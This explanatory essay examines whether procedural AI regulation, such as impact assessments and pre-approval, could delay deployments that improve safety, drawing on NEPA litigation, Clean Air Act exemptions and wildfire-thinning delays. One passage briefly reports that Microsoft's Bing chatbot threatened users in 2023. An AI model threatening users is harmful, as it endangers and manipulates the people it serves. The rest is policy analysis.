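# Could procedural AI rules block deployments that improve safety?

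## The argument and its terms

A procedural rule sets out the steps that a company or public body must take before or while it acts, but doesn't prescribe the result. In AI laws, the step is usually a written study of possible harms, an official approval or records about the system. Legislators adopt these rules to prevent harm, but it is an open question whether they can also cause harm by delaying or stopping a system that would have made people safer.

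Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The developer finishes a new version that gives dangerous answers half as often. The law requires an impact assessment before a new version goes into use, and the assessment takes four months. The hospital keeps running the old version, since the law requires nothing further for a system already in place, and some patients get bad answers that the new version would not have given. But the assessment might equally have found a fault that the developer had missed, such as an error in children's doses. Whoever writes the rule has to decide in advance whether to require the assessment for thousands of systems, without knowing which of them have such a fault.

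### Who can say no

Procedural rules differ in the power they give people outside the company. A veto point is a step at which someone can stop an action or delay it indefinitely by refusing, suing or not answering.

A documentation mandate requires a developer to write, keep or publish records about a system, but nobody has to approve the records. A regulator may fine the company for a missing or false record, usually after the system is already in use. Under pre-approval, an authority or an accredited body must approve a product before anyone uses or sells it, so the product can't be deployed if the authority refuses or doesn't answer.

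An impact assessment is a required written study of the harms a project or system might cause, usually made before it goes ahead. Assessments differ in who, if anyone, can block the project. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) examines assessments in five fields, including privacy, human rights and public budgets, and concludes that an assessment's effect depends on the relationship between the builder of a system and a forum able to demand changes to it. Without such a forum, the study is shelved and the project goes ahead. If a regulator or a court can reject the study as inadequate, the assessment works much like pre-approval. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, makes federal agencies study environmental effects before acting. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future*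 (2025), NEPA began as a disclosure rule and became a veto point, a stage at which a project can be blocked.

Even a voluntary testing scheme can give a government the power to block a model. Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser on AI, argued in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a new federal programme of "voluntary" model testing was pre-approval in practice. He cited the government's move that June to end public access to Anthropic's model Fable.

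### Deployments that lower harm

A safety-improving deployment introduces a system, update or safeguard that lowers expected harm compared with what would otherwise be in use. A system with serious faults therefore still qualifies if it replaces a worse one.

Three kinds of deployment can improve safety. A defensive system protects against attack, accident or disease. A typical example is a tool that searches software for security flaws so that programmers can fix them. Delaying the tool leaves flaws unfixed for longer, but it may be just as useful to attackers, which is a reason to review it before deployment. A corrected safeguard repairs a protection in a system already in use, such as a filter that users have learned to get around. The fault is known, perhaps widely, and the change is often small. A safer replacement does the whole job of an older system with less harm. Its advantage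 is usually the hardest to establish, because a new system can be better on average and still be worse in cases that nobody has tried.

### The premises

The argument that procedure can block safety runs as follows:

1. Some AI rules create veto points.
2. Review falls on new systems and leaves old ones alone.
3. Some new systems are safer than what they would replace.
4. Procedures are hard to remove once people rely on them.

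So the rules will block some safety improvements, and will keep blocking them even after the problem is clear. Each premise has serious critics.

### Veto points in AI rules

In *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2024), Ball argued against impact assessments on the grounds that they presume guilt. A business has to show that its software does not discriminate, but people seldom ask how the human decisions it replaces would fare under the same scrutiny. Without that comparison, Ball argued, nobody can tell whether the software is an improvement.

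Ball's later essay, *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, starts by acknowledging the best example in favor of such assessments. A bank trains a system to predict which loan applicants will repay, using records from decades in which lenders discriminated; until 1974, lenders could refuse an American woman a loan if no man co-signed it. Requiring the bank to stop and check the system adds little to the cost of the project. Ball's second example is a dentist who tries out a general-purpose model on office paperwork. Within a minute, the model has automated the forms and proposed a new pricing scheme. A law like Colorado's would require the dentist to describe the system's purpose and intended uses before deploying it, but the dentist can learn these only by using it. Ball also expects businesses to stick to a filed plan for longer than they should, since any change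 may mean new paperwork.

That last effect bears most directly on safety. A plan that is hard to revise discourages firms from switching to a safer system as much as to a riskier one. In Ball's account, the refusals come from inside the firm rather than from officials. He expects committees of cautious managers to review each use.

In *From Paralysis to Progress* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, makes the broader argument that procedures tend to become tools of obstruction for whoever has the time and money to use them. Zoning hearings, for example, draw homeowners but not the people who would have lived in the new flats. Even procedures that work as planned can use up resources meant for the goal, and the uncertainty deters some applicants from starting. He writes that an audit or reporting duty looks harmless alone, but that together such duties produce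 "procedure-induced paralysis". His evidence comes from housing and infrastructure, so his claim about AI is a prediction.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. The paper argues that process rules usually impose much lighter burdens. If a threshold based on computing power forces a few extra companies to register their models, those companies fill in some unnecessary forms, a burden the paper calls practically negligible compared with the risks at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised to carry out the heavier duties, such as risk assessments.

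The first premise therefore looks weak when applied to documentation mandates. But none of the 15 measures that Casper and his co-authors list, which include model registration, whistleblower protection and incident reports, requires official approval before a release, so their claim about light burdens does not extend to pre-approval. They also want courts to be able to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that careless record-keeping has consequences. A court that does this after an injury blocks no release, but the same documents could be used by a court with the power to halt a release until they improved, which would make that court a veto point.

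Margot Kaminski makes the opposite criticism in *The Developing Law of AI*. She regards impact assessments as light-touch regulation that leaves the harms of AI largely unaddressed and gives too few people the power to block a deployment. She wants regulators to add stronger tools.

Andrew Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, identifies two aims for assessments: to make builders think about harm early, while changes are still easy to make, and to leave a record that the public and future lawmakers can use. Selbst expects better design only from firms that feel some social obligation, because firms that merely want to comply will treat the assessment as a form to fill in. The record is useful in both cases. He doubts that assessments will be enough as a final policy, but argues that stricter rules written without the information they provide would operate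 "partly in the dark".

Frazier would replace prescribed procedures with rules about measurable outcomes such as safety and fairness, but someone first has to know what to measure. Selbst lists the power to slow development among the merits of procedural regulation, while Frazier considers it a drawback.

### Old risks and new ones

The claim that review falls mainly on new things goes back to Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). Huber noticed that US law handled old and new hazards differently. It regulated old hazards by standard setting, which let a business carry on as before until an agency showed that a hazard was significant and ordered a change. It regulated new ones by screening, which required the business to ask permission first and prove that its product was safe. A screening agency could refuse merely because it did not know enough. The law often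 required agencies to limit the cost of standards, but seldom required them to consider what would be lost by a refusal.

Screening also stops products that no regulator ever sees. Huber pointed out that if the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker will never submit it, however safe it is.

Huber thought legislatures treat new hazards more harshly than old ones mostly because of politics. Firms and their customers object to cleaning up an old hazard because it costs them money. Keeping a new product out harms the people it would have helped, but they don't object because they don't know who they are. Huber doubted that the difference arose because people know less about new hazards, since the dangers of asbestos and wood fires were poorly understood as well.

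The US Clean Air Act is the best-measured example. In 1977 Congress added a permit programme called New Source Review, which set strict limits for new and substantially modified plants but exempted existing ones. Lawmakers expected the old plants to close after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the exemption made a boiler 84 percent less likely than average to retire in a given year and kept it running about 800 more hours a year. The paper estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide caused $65 billion in damage in 1998, the worst year.

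Those numbers are weaker evidence about the effect of paperwork than they may seem. New coal boilers did face a permit process, which took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014. But they also needed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust and cost at least $25 million for a mid-sized boiler. Bialek and colleagues measured the combined effect of all the differences in requirements between old and new boilers, and most of that effect may come from the scrubbers.

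The same programme's rule on modifications matters more for AI. An old plant lost its exemption if its owner made major modifications, so owners had a reason not to make them. Bushnell and Wolfram, in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found some evidence that the threat of enforcement reduced investment in such plants, but no discernible effect on their operation. An AI rule that treats every modified system as a new one would give developers a similar reason to delay deploying a corrected safeguard.

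A good reply to Huber is that a system in use has a record. The hospital in the example can read through months of conversations with the old version and has none from the new one. Newness is a rough sign that information is missing, so an agency with few staff can use it to decide what to review first. Exempting what already exists may also be necessary to pass any law at all. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* sets out this defence alongside the argument that the bargain gets worse as old plants age. Such bargains have broad support. Grist's *Moving Beyond Vintage Differentiated Regulation* describes established firms that welcome a barrier to competitors and environmentalists who see strict rules for new plants as progress.

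It is uncertain how well the comparison with coal boilers applies to AI. Companies replace AI models within months or a few years, so an exempt system will rarely stay in use for four decades. But a delay of 496 days could last longer than a model's useful life. Legislatures also don't have to exempt old systems, and the second premise is false of any law that covers AI already in use.

### Whether the new system is safer

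Huber wrote that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace, but he gave only examples, not measurements. Gillette and Krier (1990) examined this view in detail in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*. They accepted that flying is safer than driving, and vaccination safer than going without, in terms of expected deaths and illness. They asked separately whether new technologies are also safer by the public's broader sense of risk, which includes more than mortality.

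The argument needs only the modest claim that *some* new systems are safer, which is hard to deny, but those systems are difficult to recognise beforehand. Casper and colleagues give reasons to distrust the evidence developers will offer. Companies disclose what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general ability. A new model could therefore score as safer only because it is more capable.

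If this is right, review partly tests whether the third premise holds in a given case. Huber would answer that reviewers should at least ask that question, and often the law does not let them. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sweetener aspartame, after ten years of delay, it had to find the product safe in absolute terms. It could not have approved aspartame just for being safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept on the market by a special act. Huber wanted a single agency to judge substitute products by the same criteria. Ball's demand that assessors compare software with human decisions is the same idea applied to AI.

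### Procedures that stay

Nicholas Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) supplies most of the material for the fourth premise. Bagley, a law professor at Michigan, describes how procedures have piled up around US federal agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required fairly little of them. Courts then read further duties into it, Congress passed transparency and paperwork laws, and President Reagan required a White House office to approve every major rule. President Clinton kept that requirement because control over the agencies was too useful to give up, although many observers had expected him to drop it. It has remained ever since.

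Each added step takes staff time and creates bottlenecks. The delay gives opponents more time to organise, and some steps let a gatekeeper stop the action altogether. Ball suspects that AI rules are gaining similar defenders in the consultants and lawyers who sell compliance with them.

Bagley, however, writes about the law that binds agencies, and he wants agencies to be freer to regulate business. His findings apply to AI companies only by analogy, except that an agency that wants to create a fast lane for security updates will generally have to follow that law's procedures itself. He also grants that procedures have benefits, and says that good evidence is lacking on whether most of them do more good than harm. Two studies by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found no sign that rule-making had stalled. Bagley replies that most of the rules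 counted are routine, while the worry is about the few big ones.

Permanence can also be a merit, because a procedure that is hard to remove protects good safety rules along with bad ones. Bagley notes that courts stopped the first Trump administration from suspending several Obama-era rules without following the required steps. Legislators can limit the problem when they draft the law. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting of the most capable models, recommends that any decision to block a release be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible.

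### A test for delay

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that *some* improvements will be lost, not that a rule does more harm than good. Few people on either side would deny that some will be lost. The critics of procedure also accept some oversight. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose duties for large AI developers in place of rules for particular models, and Ball and Frazier have proposed a voluntary testing scheme, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast. The two sides disagree about how much delay a given amount of checking is worth.

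Gillette and Krier state the usual goal of risk management as minimising the sum of two costs, those of risk and those of avoiding it. Applied to a review that holds up new systems, this yields a simple test. Review pays when

p·c·L > (1 − p)·(h0 − h1)·T

The left side is the harm that review prevents. A share p of the systems that developers submit is harmful, review catches a share c of those, and each one caught would have caused a loss L. The right side is the harm that review causes. The remaining systems, a share 1 − p, are improvements. Each of them waits T months, during which the old system does harm h0 a month where the new one would have done h1.

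Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1, c is 0.5, L is 200 units of harm and h0 − h1 is 4 units a month. Out of 100 systems, ten are harmful and review catches five of them, which prevents 1,000 units of harm. The other 90 are improvements, and delaying them adds 360 units of harm a month. Review therefore reduces total harm if it takes less than about 2.8 months and increases it if it takes longer.

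Even if better reviewers caught every harmful system, the break-even delay would rise only to 5.6 months, so on these numbers a six-month review would still not be justified. The size of the possible loss matters far more, and with L at 2,000 the break-even delay exceeds two years. Much of the disagreement about AI rules is probably about L, since people who expect rare disasters will accept long delays that people who think mainly of ordinary faults will not. The result also depends on the type of deployment. For a corrected safeguard, p may be as low as 0.02, which reduces the break-even delay to about two weeks if the other numbers are unchanged. A documentation mandate that lets the system be used immediately has a T near zero, so it passes almost automatically, which is the argument for light process rules.

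The test treats every improvement as if it were eventually approved, but reviewers sometimes refuse a good system, and some developers, like Huber's pesticide maker, never apply. It also leaves out the cost of the review itself. On the other side, it omits two benefits of review. Developers who expect a review may take more care, which lowers p before the review begins, and the review produces the public record that Selbst values most. Finally, the test adds up harm without regard to who suffers it, though Gillette and Krier argue that the distribution of risk also matters, partly for reasons of justice.

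Before the review, p and h1 are guesses, and the developer, who has the best information, also has a stake in the answer. T, the length of the wait, can be hard to predict too, even if a statute sets a deadline. Where an outsider can sue over the quality of a study, T depends on the courts and on how much further study an agency does in the hope of avoiding a lawsuit.

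## US environmental review: how a duty to write reports became grounds for lawsuits

NEPA, the US environmental review law, gives nobody the power to refuse a project. It requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their own projects and of the permits they issue to private companies, but it leaves the decisions to the agencies. Finishing a review neither grants nor denies approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, although an agency may have to finish one before it can issue a permit. During the 1970s, judges and officials turned this duty into a way to block projects, mostly without any vote in Congress. Congress left most of their changes in place until December 2026.

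### From a statement to a lawsuit

The Act requires an agency to prepare a "detailed statement" for every major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the effects the agency expects, the harms it cannot avoid and the alternatives it could choose. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who advised the Senate, had pressed for such a requirement because he thought agencies would ignore a law that only declared good intentions. The Act did not mention lawsuits or say how detailed the statement had to be, who would judge it or what would happen if it was poor.

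Courts filled these gaps. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 already let people ask a judge to set aside an agency action that harmed them, and opponents of federal projects began to use it to enforce NEPA. The decisive case was *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, decided by a federal appeals court in Washington in 1971. It concerned a nuclear power station under construction on Chesapeake Bay. The commission's rules called for an environmental statement, but let the board that ruled on licences ignore it unless someone raised an environmental objection. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that this reading of NEPA "makes a mockery of the Act". He accepted that courts should rarely overrule an agency's final weighing of costs and benefits, but said they had to reverse its decision if it had not properly carried out the required steps.

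So a judge could stop a power station because the study of its harms was inadequate, but not because the station was harmful. Over the following years, courts began asking whether an agency had taken a "hard look" at the consequences, a phrase the Supreme Court adopted in 1976. The Supreme Court also insisted that the duty was purely procedural, and said in 1989 that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. An agency may approve a project that will do great damage, provided it has described the damage properly. Whatever opponents dislike about a project, their NEPA claim has to argue that the study left something out, such as an alternative route or a newer survey of a rare bird. They can usually find an omission, because no study covers everything.

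The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which NEPA created, issued regulations in 1978 that bound every agency. The regulations set a guideline of under 150 pages for the main text of most full statements. They also provided for a shorter study, the environmental assessment, which agencies could use to decide whether an action was significant enough to need a full statement. Assessments saved a great deal of work, but they gave opponents another kind of document to challenge. If an agency concluded from a 40-page assessment that a road would do no significant harm, an opponent could sue over the assessment and demand the full statement.

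NEPA set no time limit for these suits, so the general six-year limit for suits against the federal government applied. Congress shortened the limit for highway projects to 180 days in 2005 and 150 days in 2012, but kept the six-year limit for most other projects. While a case was pending, a judge could issue a preliminary injunction, an order to stop work until the court decided. A judge who found the study inadequate could also cancel the approval, and the agency then had to redo the study before approving the project again. In 2010, the Supreme Court warned lower courts not to order a halt automatically when they found a violation. Even so, a bank might hesitate to lend for a project whose approval a court could cancel.

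Agencies responded by writing more, because leaving out a marginal effect risked a lawsuit and including it only added pages. Council on Environmental Quality surveys published in 2020 found that final impact statements averaged 661 pages and that a full review took four and a half years on average. Fear of lawsuits is only part of the explanation. John Ruple and colleagues (2022) examined about 41,000 US Forest Service decisions and traced many delays to other causes, including small budgets, staff turnover and slow answers from permit applicants. It is hard to tell how much shorter the reviews would have been if nobody could sue.

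An AI law that only required an impact assessment would leave courts to settle the same questions that NEPA left open in 1970, though AI laws differ in whether they let outsiders sue.

### Three levels of review

Most federal actions don't need a full statement. An agency can decide in advance that a class of actions, such as resurfacing roads, normally has no significant effect, and place it under a categorical exclusion. Officials then check only for unusual circumstances, such as a protected species on the site, and often record the check on a short form.

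If no exclusion covers an action and its effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment. This ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", after which the agency may go ahead, or in a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement. For a full statement, the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and answers them in a final version before issuing its decision.

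The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95 percent of reviews were categorical exclusions, fewer than 5 percent were assessments and fewer than 1 percent were full statements.

An agency that chooses too low a level of review may lose in court, so it has a reason to choose a higher level than the action needs. Sometimes even the company that wants the permit prefers the longer study, probably because it is easier to defend. As introduced in the Senate, the permitting bill that became law in December 2026 let a project's sponsor request a full statement in place of an assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

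### How many projects end up in court

Two often-quoted figures on NEPA lawsuits seem to contradict each other. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) reviewed about 1,500 federal court cases and found that opponents had sued over roughly one in 450 decisions. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) found lawsuits against 28 percent of the projects it studied, and against nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

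Both figures are right, because they are fractions of different totals. Ruple and Race counted every NEPA decision by every federal agency, roughly 50,000 a year, nearly all of them categorical exclusions for routine work. One in 450 decisions led to a lawsuit, or about 110 suits a year. Bennon and Wilson counted only 355 large energy and transport projects, all of which needed a full environmental impact statement and finished their reviews between 2010 and 2018. Twenty-eight percent of these projects faced lawsuits, which is about 100 projects over nine years, or 11 a year, and those can all be among the 110.

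*The Procedural Hangover* (2025), from the Breakthrough Institute, a California research group that argues for faster permitting, covers more than 1,400 cases in federal district and appeals courts. Full statements made up 1 percent of NEPA reviews but 37 percent of the district court rulings. If suits are distributed like rulings, about 41 of the 110 suits a year concern full statements and 69 concern other reviews. Opponents would then be suing over about one in 12 full statements and about one in 700 other reviews. The rate is higher still for large energy and transport projects.

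The higher figure is more relevant to whether procedure blocks improvements. Routine projects, such as resurfacing a road, seldom make anyone much safer. A project that would replace something much worse, such as a solar farm that lets a coal plant close, is more likely to be large and new, which puts it in the small group of projects that are often challenged in court. An AI law could likewise have a low average rate of challenges but a high rate for the deployments that matter most.

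The exact litigation rate for solar projects is uncertain. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports a July 2025 study by Resources for the Future, an economic research institute, which found that opponents went to court over nearly a third of the solar projects with full statements and half of the wind projects. The solar figure is about half the rate that Bennon and Wilson found. The samples are probably so small that a few cases could change the rates substantially.

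### How long the suits last and who wins

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), compiled with lawyers from the firm Holland & Knight, covers only cases that went to federal appeals courts. Agencies won about 80 percent of the 387 cases it found between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal.

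The institute's 2025 report added the district courts, where most suits began. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years. In 26 percent of the rulings, judges found a legal flaw in the agency's review and ordered the agency to revise or redo it.

The 4.2-year figure is so much higher than the 19-month one for several reasons. Suits that go on to an appeal last longer than those that end in a district court. A few very long cases also raise an average without affecting a median. Finally, the 4.2 years include the time before anyone sued, but projects in the 2025 report typically faced their first suit less than six months after final approval, so few opponents took advantage of the six-year limit.

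The Breakthrough Institute concluded from its appeals data that NEPA litigation "overwhelmingly functions as a form of delay", since agencies usually win in the end. For example, agencies won 71 percent of the appeals about energy projects, but the institute says that litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Forest projects, including thinning meant to limit wildfires, drew even more lawsuits.

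But a developer may keep building during a case unless a judge orders a halt. The 4.2-year average measures elapsed time, and the 3.9-year figure appears to do the same, so neither shows how long work stopped. The comparison by Resources for the Future measures delay better because it looks at when projects began operating. Projects that opponents challenged in court took 53 months, and the others took 38. This 15-month gap may still overstate the effect of the suits, because opponents are more likely to sue over big projects on difficult sites, which would have been slow anyway.

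The spread in how long lawsuits take may matter as much as the average. A developer deciding whether to apply cannot know if the lawsuit will take no time at all, 19 months or more than six years. Some developers will drop a project that could survive a typical suit but not a very long one.

### What the counts miss

Eric Biber, who teaches environmental law at Berkeley, criticised the 2025 report in *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* on Legal Planet. He thinks the report is better than the institute's earlier study and has useful data on timing, but that its recommendations go far beyond the evidence.

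The report leaves out many suits because it includes only those that led to a decision in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Biber thinks it plausible that cases which settle or go unreported end sooner than the rest, in which case the true median is below 19 months.

The report also covers only projects that were challenged in court. It doesn't count the others, so it can't show what share of projects end up in court or whether opponents are more likely to sue over clean energy projects than fossil fuel projects. The report includes the second caveat. Biber would like researchers to take an important category, such as transmission lines, list every proposed project, and record how many were approved and how many faced a lawsuit. Bennon and Wilson did part of this for large projects, but only for those that had completed a review.

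Biber's most basic objection is to the use of win rates. The institute wants reforms that discourage frivolous suits, and plaintiffs' low success rate suggests that there are many. Biber replies that, according to legal scholarship, success rates are very weak evidence of whether suits have merit. One reason is that the disputes that reach a ruling are not a random sample. An agency whose lawyers realise that a study is indefensible may withdraw it and fix it, which isn't recorded as a win for the plaintiff. Another reason is that a group that cares a great deal about the outcome may reasonably bring a cheap suit with one chance in four of success.

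The 26 percent can also count in favour of the lawsuits. In those rulings, a judge found a federal agency's study legally inadequate and made the agency repair it, even though agencies knew that opponents would search these studies for mistakes. But the figure does not show how serious the mistakes were, because a legal flaw may be an overlooked hazard or a badly explained conclusion.

Review can also improve a project without a lawsuit. In 1998 the US Department of Energy published a draft statement on the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and commenters pointed out that it did not consider wildfire. The department added an analysis of the risk, and the laboratory cleared trees and brush around buildings that held radioactive material. In May 2000 a wildfire burned thousands of acres of laboratory land, but the main nuclear buildings survived.

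Biber notes that the threat of a suit may change many projects that nobody challenges, for better or worse. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026), in a memo on the bill that became the December 2026 law, wrote that the review period also gives environmental groups time to organise and inform the public. Counts of lawsuits don't capture these benefits. They also miss some of the harms, such as the loss of projects that developers never proposed because they expected years in court.

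### Half a century of corrections

Complaints about long reviews are nearly as old as the Act, and the 1978 page limit was an early response. Congress set no general limits until June 2023, when it passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act. The law gave agencies two years to finish a full statement and one year to finish an assessment. It also limited full statements to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, and assessments to 75. If an agency missed a deadline, the applicant could ask a court to set a new one. But the page limits did not cover appendices, so agencies could move material there. The law also did not restrict lawsuits over what a study had left out, so agencies still had the same reason to include everything.

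In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court changed how judges should treat such omissions. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator had produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court cancelled the approval in 2023, partly because it found that the statement did not adequately cover oil drilling at one end of the route and refining at the other.

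The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. According to Bookbinder's summary, it held that the regulator did not have to consider the drilling and refining, and that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on what a review covers and how well it describes the effects. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a "legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak". The ruling makes it harder for opponents to win, but they can still sue. The railway's backers won their case about three and a half years after the regulator approved the line.

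In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 221 to 196 to pass the SPEED Act, a bill to speed up reviews and limit lawsuits over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). The SPEED Act has not become law. The Senate instead passed its own broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), and the House accepted it on December 1, 2026. President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

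Joule Post and Bookbinder describe the new limits on NEPA lawsuits:

| | Before | Under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Up to six years for most projects | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone with an injury from the decision | Only people who raised the issue in the public comment period and allege direct harm |
| Halting work during the case | A judge could order it over a likely NEPA violation | A judge cannot order it over a NEPA violation alone |
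| If the study is inadequate | A judge could cancel the approval | A judge can only send the study back, and the project may go ahead meanwhile |

The shorter time limit probably matters least, though it received much of the attention. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, thought 150 days was enough for any group that had followed the review. The Breakthrough Institute's data on how soon opponents sue support the same conclusion.

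The limit on what a judge can order matters far more, because opponents can still win a NEPA case but winning no longer stops the project. The law has returned NEPA close to its original text, which created a duty to write a report. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), a proposed revision of the bill, says that NEPA "prescribes a procedure" and mandates no particular outcome.

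Critics think Congress went too far. Bookbinder expects agencies to put "absolutely minimal effort" into reviews, because a bad one no longer puts the project at risk. Agencies also face new pressure to finish quickly. In the version of the bill he analysed, if an agency missed a deadline, the senior career officials responsible for the review had to spend at least half their working week fixing the problem, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the work was complete. In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, the legal scholar Steve Vladeck (2026) objected that the bill sharply limited the courts' role in reviewing unlawful environmental decisions.

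Supporters of the bill expect NEPA to keep some force. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that backed the bill, commissioned a legal analysis from Arnold & Porter after seventeen state attorneys general raised objections. The firm concluded that the bill left most remedies under other federal permitting laws in place. An agency defending a permit under one of those laws will still want a sound environmental study. The change may also be smaller than it looks in the table. Bookbinder himself observed that courts had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over a poor study, since the agency would probably reach the same decision after correcting it.

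If Bookbinder is right about the incentives, the new law's weakness is the opposite of the old one's. Watkins and colleagues found that an assessment's effect depends on a forum that can demand changes. A court that can order a better study but cannot delay the project is a weak forum. Congress could have chosen a middle course, such as letting judges halt a project only if the study missed a serious and irreversible harm.

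The first general deadlines came nearly 52 years after the *Calvert Cliffs* decision, and the law that stopped judges from cancelling permits over NEPA came 55 years after it. Opponents of projects defended their power to sue. Support for reform grew partly because delay had begun to hurt projects that many environmentalists wanted. Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026) reports that renewable energy developers, oil and gas companies and trade unions lobbied for the bill. Even so, most House Democrats voted against it, and their leaders said that it "guts" NEPA, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

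Parts of the old system will last a little longer. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and people who never commented on a project can still sue if its comment period ended before the President signed the law.

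## Forest thinning and controlled burns delayed while fire risk grew

The US Forest Service thins forests and sets controlled burns largely to make wildfires less dangerous, whereas most large projects that go through NEPA review have some purpose other than safety, such as carrying oil or generating power. The agency has to review each thinning or burning project before work starts, and the forest can burn in the meantime. The agency needs no review to leave the forest alone, just as the hospital in the earlier example needed no assessment to keep its old system.

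### What the treatments do

US agencies spent much of the twentieth century putting out forest fires. Before then, small fires were frequent in the dry forests of the western interior, and Indigenous people lit many of them. Radcliffe, in *Dry forest fuel and biodiversity management in the Pacific Northwest*, attributes today's unusually heavy load of brush and young trees to the loss of those fires. Foresters call shrubs and low branches "ladder fuels" because flames climb them into the treetops. A fire that spreads through the treetops is very hard to stop, and it kills large trees that would have survived a fire on the ground.

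Foresters use two main treatments. In mechanical thinning, crews use machines to remove small trees and brush. In a prescribed burn, they light a planned fire in mild weather to consume dead wood and undergrowth. The two work best together, since thinning can leave cut branches on the ground that a burn then removes. Downey's *The Vital Role of Categorical Exclusions in Forest Restoration Projects* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found the combination made later wildfires in the same area 62 to 72 percent less severe.

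Firefighters saw something similar in Oregon's 2021 Bootleg Fire, which burned about 400,000 acres. They reported that the fire dropped to the ground where crews had both thinned the forest and done controlled burns. An area where planned burns were behind schedule reportedly suffered more damage. These reports are weaker evidence than the meta-analysis because wind and terrain also differ from place to place.

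Radcliffe describes the benefits of thinning and controlled burns as local and limited to the years just after the work, and notes important gaps in what researchers know. A U.S. Forest Service bibliography includes a short section on studies that found the treatments ineffective.

Thinning and controlled burns can also do harm. Machines can damage soil and streams, and thinning can remove the dense cover that some animals need. Burns sometimes escape. The Hermit's Peak Fire in New Mexico in 2022 began as a controlled burn, and the atmospheric scientist Cliff Mass said the Forest Service had lit it in poor conditions, with too much wind (Worcester, 2022, *Red Tape Stokes Devastating Wildfires*). An environmental study would probably not have prevented that mistake, because officials finish the study long before they know the weather on the day of the burn.

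### How long the work waits

The best-known figures on the delay come from the Property and Environment Research Center (PERC), a Montana institute that favours market-based conservation. Its researchers combined the Forest Service's database of NEPA decisions with a second dataset and measured the time from the start of a project to the first work on the ground. According to the summary of their results by Sutherland and Edwards (2022), *How Environmental Red Tape Inflames Wildfire Risk*, thinning took an average of 3.6 years to begin, and burning took 4.7 years.

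The wait was longer for projects with more demanding reviews. Burns took 3.6 years to begin under a categorical exclusion, 5.6 years with an environmental assessment and 7.2 years with a full environmental impact statement. PERC's policy director gave Congress the time spent in review itself, in Downey (2022), *Prepared Statement of Hannah Downey*. Subtracting it from the total shows how much of the wait had other causes:

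| Average years | Until work begins | In NEPA review | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning, exclusion | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Thinning, full statement | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Burn, exclusion | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Burn, full statement | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

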